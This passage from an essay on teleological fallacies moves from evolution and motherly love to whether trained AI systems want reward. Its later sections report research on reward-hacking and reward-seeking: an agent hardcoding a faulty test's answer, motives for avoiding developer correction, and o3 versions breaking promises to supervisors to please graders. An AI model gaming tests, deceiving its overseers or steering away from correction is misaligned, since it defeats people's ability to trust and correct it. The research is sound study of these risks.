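Whether something produced by evolution or training is an agent by this definition depends largely on whether the process that produced it counts as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is one. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for reinforcement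 learning. A trained system with fixed settings generally won't adapt to a changed environment, but training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour. In the coin experiment, for example, moving the coin after training rarely redirected the agent, while moving it in some training levels often did.

Some systems are exceptions because they can respond to new information after training. For example, an AI system might stop using a command after someone tells it that the command now deletes files instead of copying them. It has then adapted to a change in what its action does, although its settings have not changed. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses a similar definition of an agent and proves a stronger result. If a system would choose almost as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, its pattern of choices contains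 enough information to reconstruct a causal model of that environment. Attributing something like a driver's mental map to such a system is justified.

By the same reasoning, a population counts as goal-directed if natural selection is included, because a trait becomes more or less common over the generations when its effects change. But selection acts on the effects that existing variants have had and does not look ahead, so it can still get stuck as water does. Wade's beetles adapted to his selection, yet a person planning on their behalf would probably have predicted the wrong adaptation. Showing that a process adapts to consequences is therefore not enough to justify predicting it by imagining what a human would plan. It also matters how the process finds its options and which ones it favours, even for an AI system that really does plan.

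### Purpose without a human mind

One reader of the post objected that Yudkowsky assumes what he needs to prove. The reader argued that even though humans reason about purposes, it doesn't follow that only humans have them, so it is unfair to call every non-human purpose anthropomorphic. Aristotle had already rejected that inference in his *Physics*, citing spiders and swallows, which make webs and nests without deliberating.

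The objection is fair in that defining the fallacy as attributing goals to things without goals doesn't tell us which things lack them. The causal test gives an independent way to tell, and it doesn't favour humans, since a mouse or a firm can pass. The case against planning on water's behalf rests on the planner's failure to predict the puddle, so it doesn't depend on any view about where purpose can exist.

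McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, go further and argue that purpose and mechanism are not opposites. For them, goal-directed behaviour is persistent, meaning that the system gets back on course after a disturbance, and plastic, meaning that it can head for the goal from many starting points. They think a larger physical structure around the system, which they call a field, makes this behaviour possible. For example, a sunflower has internal mechanisms that turn its head, but sunlight provides the direction. If a passing animal bends the plant, the light can still guide it back.

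All the causes in this account are physical, and none lies in the future. McShea and Babcock also treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A ball rolling in a bowl has a little of it, a dung beetle that steers by the Milky Way has much more, and human wanting may be a very complex version of the same thing. They admit that the claim about human wanting is speculative and lacks positive evidence.

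Their argument is a good reason not to divide the world into planners and everything else. A bacterium that swims towards food has no planner, but unlike a thrown stone, it corrects its course. Yudkowsky says little about such cases in his post. Even so, calling the ball goal-directed in their sense doesn't make it safe to predict its behaviour by planning on its behalf. A nudged ball will roll back to the bottom of its bowl, but if the bowl has two dips, the ball can settle in the shallower one, even with the deeper one just over the ridge.

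## Teleological capture: inferring a motive from the reason a behaviour exists

A mother who pulls her child off a railway track has a goal, so it is correct to think of her as a planner. Teleological capture is the mistake of assuming that her goal must be whatever made motherly love evolve. Yudkowsky traces how people slip into this mistake through statements that sound alike. The last row below is the conclusion he warns against.

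| Statement | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Loving mothers left more offspring than mothers who abandoned their children to the wolves | A fact about the past |
| Natural selection produced motherly love in order to preserve the species | Selection had an aim, and the species was the beneficiary |
| The purpose of a mother's loving acts is to increase her fitness (her success in passing on her genes) | True if "purpose" means evolved function, but not if it means motive |
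| A mother who saves her child is really trying to increase her fitness | A fact about her mind |

The second statement is already wrong, because selection has no aims and favoured love for its effect on the mothers' own descendants. But the claim about the mother's motive appears only in the final step, where "purpose" no longer means function. We can't infer what this mother wants from facts about which mothers left more offspring.

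Yudkowsky thinks people confuse a behaviour's motive with its evolutionary cause because they put both in a single mental category, purpose. A mother who rescues her child acts out of love, and she is capable of that love because it helped her ancestors' children survive. People who see both love and fitness as purposes of the rescue feel they have to choose between them.

The two explanations make different predictions in unusual cases. Suppose a hospital tells a mother that it sent her home with another couple's baby six years ago. If her goal had been to spread her genes, she would now have no reason to save the child from a train, whereas a mother who loves the child would still do it.

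Yudkowsky finds the same pattern in arguments about cooperation and charity. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to help or exploit each other, cooperation can benefit a player because the other player can retaliate later. Some people conclude from this that altruists are secretly selfish. Others conclude that donors give for status because charity raises their status. Some donors surely do, but we would have to see who still gives when nobody will know to find out which ones.

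### The sociobiological fallacy

The psychologist David Buss described the evolutionary version of this error in *Evolutionary Social Psychology* (1990), 18 years before the post. He called it the "sociobiological fallacy", which means confusing a theory of the process that created our psychological mechanisms with a theory of what those mechanisms do. Sweat glands exist because people who had them left more descendants, but all they do is cool the body. Buss also points out that more people fear snakes than cars, although cars now kill and injure far more people. This is easier to explain if people inherited specific fears that were useful to their ancestors than if they pursue survival and reproduction as such.

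Yudkowsky's version is broader, because it also covers supposed purposes that have nothing to do with evolution.

One reader suggested that the post misrepresented people who say that everyone is out to reproduce, because they mean a goal implicit in the behaviour, not one that anybody has "in mind". This defence works only if the implicit goal is an evolved function, in which case the claim implies nothing about motives. If the goal is an unconscious desire, the claim is still about the person's mind and needs its own evidence.

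The philosopher David Buller argued that evolutionary psychologists make such claims themselves, despite Buss's warning. Hagen's *Response to Buller* reproduces Buller's essay and answers it point by point. One of Buller's examples is a suggestion by the researchers Robin Baker and Mark Bellis that a man whose condom slips off "accidentally" may be following an unconscious programme to reproduce. Buller replies that if people had such unconscious goals, they ought to be better at achieving them. Condoms would slip off more often, and more women would forget their pills. He thinks it simpler to suppose that people want sex and love, and care about their children, as they appear to.

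Buller traces the confusion to the phrase "in order to", which has two meanings. If he goes to the freezer in order to get ice cream, the thought of ice cream is one cause of his going. If a male lion kills cubs in order to make their mother fertile again, the phrase means only that killing cubs had this effect in the past and so helped ancestral males reproduce. Because the wording is the same, people can easily put both meanings in one chain of purposes and treat the evolutionary function as a deeper motive behind the everyday one.

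Hagen, an evolutionary psychologist, agrees that these inferences are wrong but denies that they are common or central to the field. One theory proposes that women who have affairs prefer men with symmetrical bodies because symmetry was a sign of good genes. Buller says this theory requires a desire for good genes. Hagen answers that it requires only that a woman's brain registers symmetry and that she finds the man attractive. Neither counted how often researchers make the mistake, so Buller's examples show that it happens in the field but not how common it is.

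Hagen adds that nobody can aim to maximise fitness, because an organism's fitness will be known only in the future. This is less convincing, since people pursue many things they can't yet measure, and someone could set out to have as many grandchildren as possible. The use of contraception is better evidence that most people have no such aim.

### Asking what love is for

A reader argued that thinking about evolutionary purposes can be useful in practice. In the reader's example, someone becomes so infatuated with a "reborn doll", a very lifelike model of a baby, that they stop seeing other people. Asking what love is for seems to show that they should resist the feeling. Similarly, asking what hunger is for can help someone resist sweets.

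Yudkowsky replied that the argument happens to be right about the doll but is wrong in many other cases. The reader had also expected everyone to agree, before hearing anything about evolution, that loving the doll was a bad idea, so that judgement must have come from somewhere else. Someone then asked the reader about birth control, which defeats the evolutionary purpose of sex. The reader would use it, and admitted to applying the principle inconsistently.

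The reader then imagined a doll owner who says that the doll gives her something to protect and takes up less of her time than a baby would. Evolution doesn't supply an objection to this, because she can agree about why love evolved and still want to keep the doll. The history of a desire can explain why it sometimes harms people, as the taste for sugar does, but we recognise the harm by looking at their health and happiness.

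### The same inference about AI

The post does not apply teleological capture to AI, but two familiar arguments have the same form:

- Developers built this assistant to help people, so it wants to help people.
- Training rewarded this system for its behaviour, so it wants reward.

The AI researcher Alex Turner criticised the second argument in 2022, in response to forecasts that he thought treated reward as a trained system's goal by definition. On his account, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. A robot rewarded for picking up litter may acquire a habit of grabbing litter when it sees some, without any notion of reward.

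Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain why both arguments fail. They treat a motivation as something in the system that favours the actions it expects to produce a particular result. They ask which motivations produce behaviour that training would strengthen. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases its program passes plus a score from a reward model, another AI system that rates the work.

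Suppose a task has ten tests, each worth one point, and one of them is faulty and expects a wrong answer. A correct program passes nine and gets 5 more points from the reward model, for a total of 14. If the agent adds a line that gives the faulty test the answer it expects, and the reward model still gives 5 points, the total is 15. Agents with very different motives would add the line, and their behaviour might differ only later. It could differ, for example, in a situation Mallen and Shlegeris describe, where developers credibly offer high reward for doing something harmful.

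| What the agent wants | Reward on the task | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 15 | Accepts |
| Influence after release | 15 | Declines, because accepting would make developers try to change it |
| Long-term power, for some further end | 15 | Probably declines, for the same reason |
| A mixture of things, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | 15 | Depends on the mixture |
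| To write the program its developers intended | 14 | Declines |

Training on this task works against the motive the developers intended, so the fact that they built the agent to help is weak evidence that it wants to help. The training does not favour the desire for reward over the three other motives that earn 15. Even the offer leaves some doubt, because an agent that wants to help and one that wants power may both decline it.

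Rewards alone therefore don't determine an agent's motive, which also depends on what the agent learned from human writing before reinforcement learning and on how easily a network can represent each motive. The intended motive may also survive. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish training without ever trying certain tricks that would have raised their reward, so training never strengthens those tricks. They also admit that the order of events could matter more than their model allows, since an agent that loses points early for a clumsy trick may never try a subtler version that would have worked.

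### When a system does seek reward

The conclusion of a bad argument can still be true. One reason to take this one more seriously for AI than for mothers is that a language model may have read a great deal about how developers train and score language models. Ancestral mothers had never heard of genes, so they could not have aimed to spread them.

Whether a model cheats does not show whether it is seeking reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, which means working out what would earn reward and acting on it. An AI player in a boat-racing game was reward-hacking when it went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model that avoids cheating on a test only because it expects a grader to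 catch it is behaving as intended but still seeking reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the motive by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and checking whether its behaviour changed to match. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

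The team made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents such as articles and memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. For the other copy, the team swapped the two goals. The two authorities had to conflict because a model that learned only what the grader rewarded might assume that people wanted the same thing and do it for their sake.

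Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. In about 300 attempts per condition, the copies broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
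| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader. It already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before seeing any documents, so the documents did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. The rate fell sharply, to 9%, when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents described a leadership that preferred the opposite.

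Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed much less during training when two of those other authorities conflicted, which makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their shorter account of the study, also describes a case in which a user asked a late version for a random odd number. A stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

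To check the method, the team trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority. The method identified the right authority every time on short programming tasks, but on the three other kinds of task, the copy trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The team also tested a version of the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. This version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Reward-seeking increased along with reward-hacking in this case, although the two are different.

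Even a clear positive result doesn't reveal the final motive. An agent that wants reward for its own sake and an agent that pleases graders to gain power later would both follow the grader in this experiment. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure does not distinguish between the two.

The result also may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may not seek reward, or the setup may have been poor. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model might reflect a poor setup. Their evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run of o3. For now, "it was trained on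 reward, so it wants reward" seems roughly right about late versions of o3 in some tests, but unsupported as a general rule.

### How a trait spreads without a purpose

Training can make a trait more common even if nobody wants it and it does nothing to earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average level of a trait in a population. Here the population consists of a model's possible answers. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, T the average amount across all answers, and w the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The average of w is 1. Then

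ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E(w Δs)

The first term, selection, is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. The second term covers changes in the same answer's trait score from one version of the model to the next. It is zero for traits that depend only on the answer itself, such as its length.

Suppose 40 of every 100 programs that a model writes begin with a comment. Of these, 30 pass their tests, compared with 20 of the 60 programs without a comment. A training step makes passing programs 1.5 times as likely and failing ones half as likely. The share that begin with a comment is now

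(30 × 1.5 + 10 × 0.5) / 100 = 50%

The rise from 40% to 50% comes entirely from the first term. The comments had no effect on whether a program passed the tests, and they spread only because they happened to be more common in programs that passed. They had no purpose, though someone who saw the increase might look for one.

Motives are harder to track this way than comments are. A model may represent the same internal trait differently after each training step, so researchers may have to keep refitting their measure of it, which would make the second term hard to interpret.

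Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a separate framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that developers can find and address the pressures that spread unwanted traits. The team tested it on different reinforcement learning setups and models.

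Mallen and Shlegeris informally describe one pressure that could favour reward-seeking. An agent that works out what the grader rewards can score well on a new task immediately, whereas one with a separate habit for each familiar task does badly. If training produced a reward-seeking agent, it really would want reward, but past scores alone would still explain how it came to want it.
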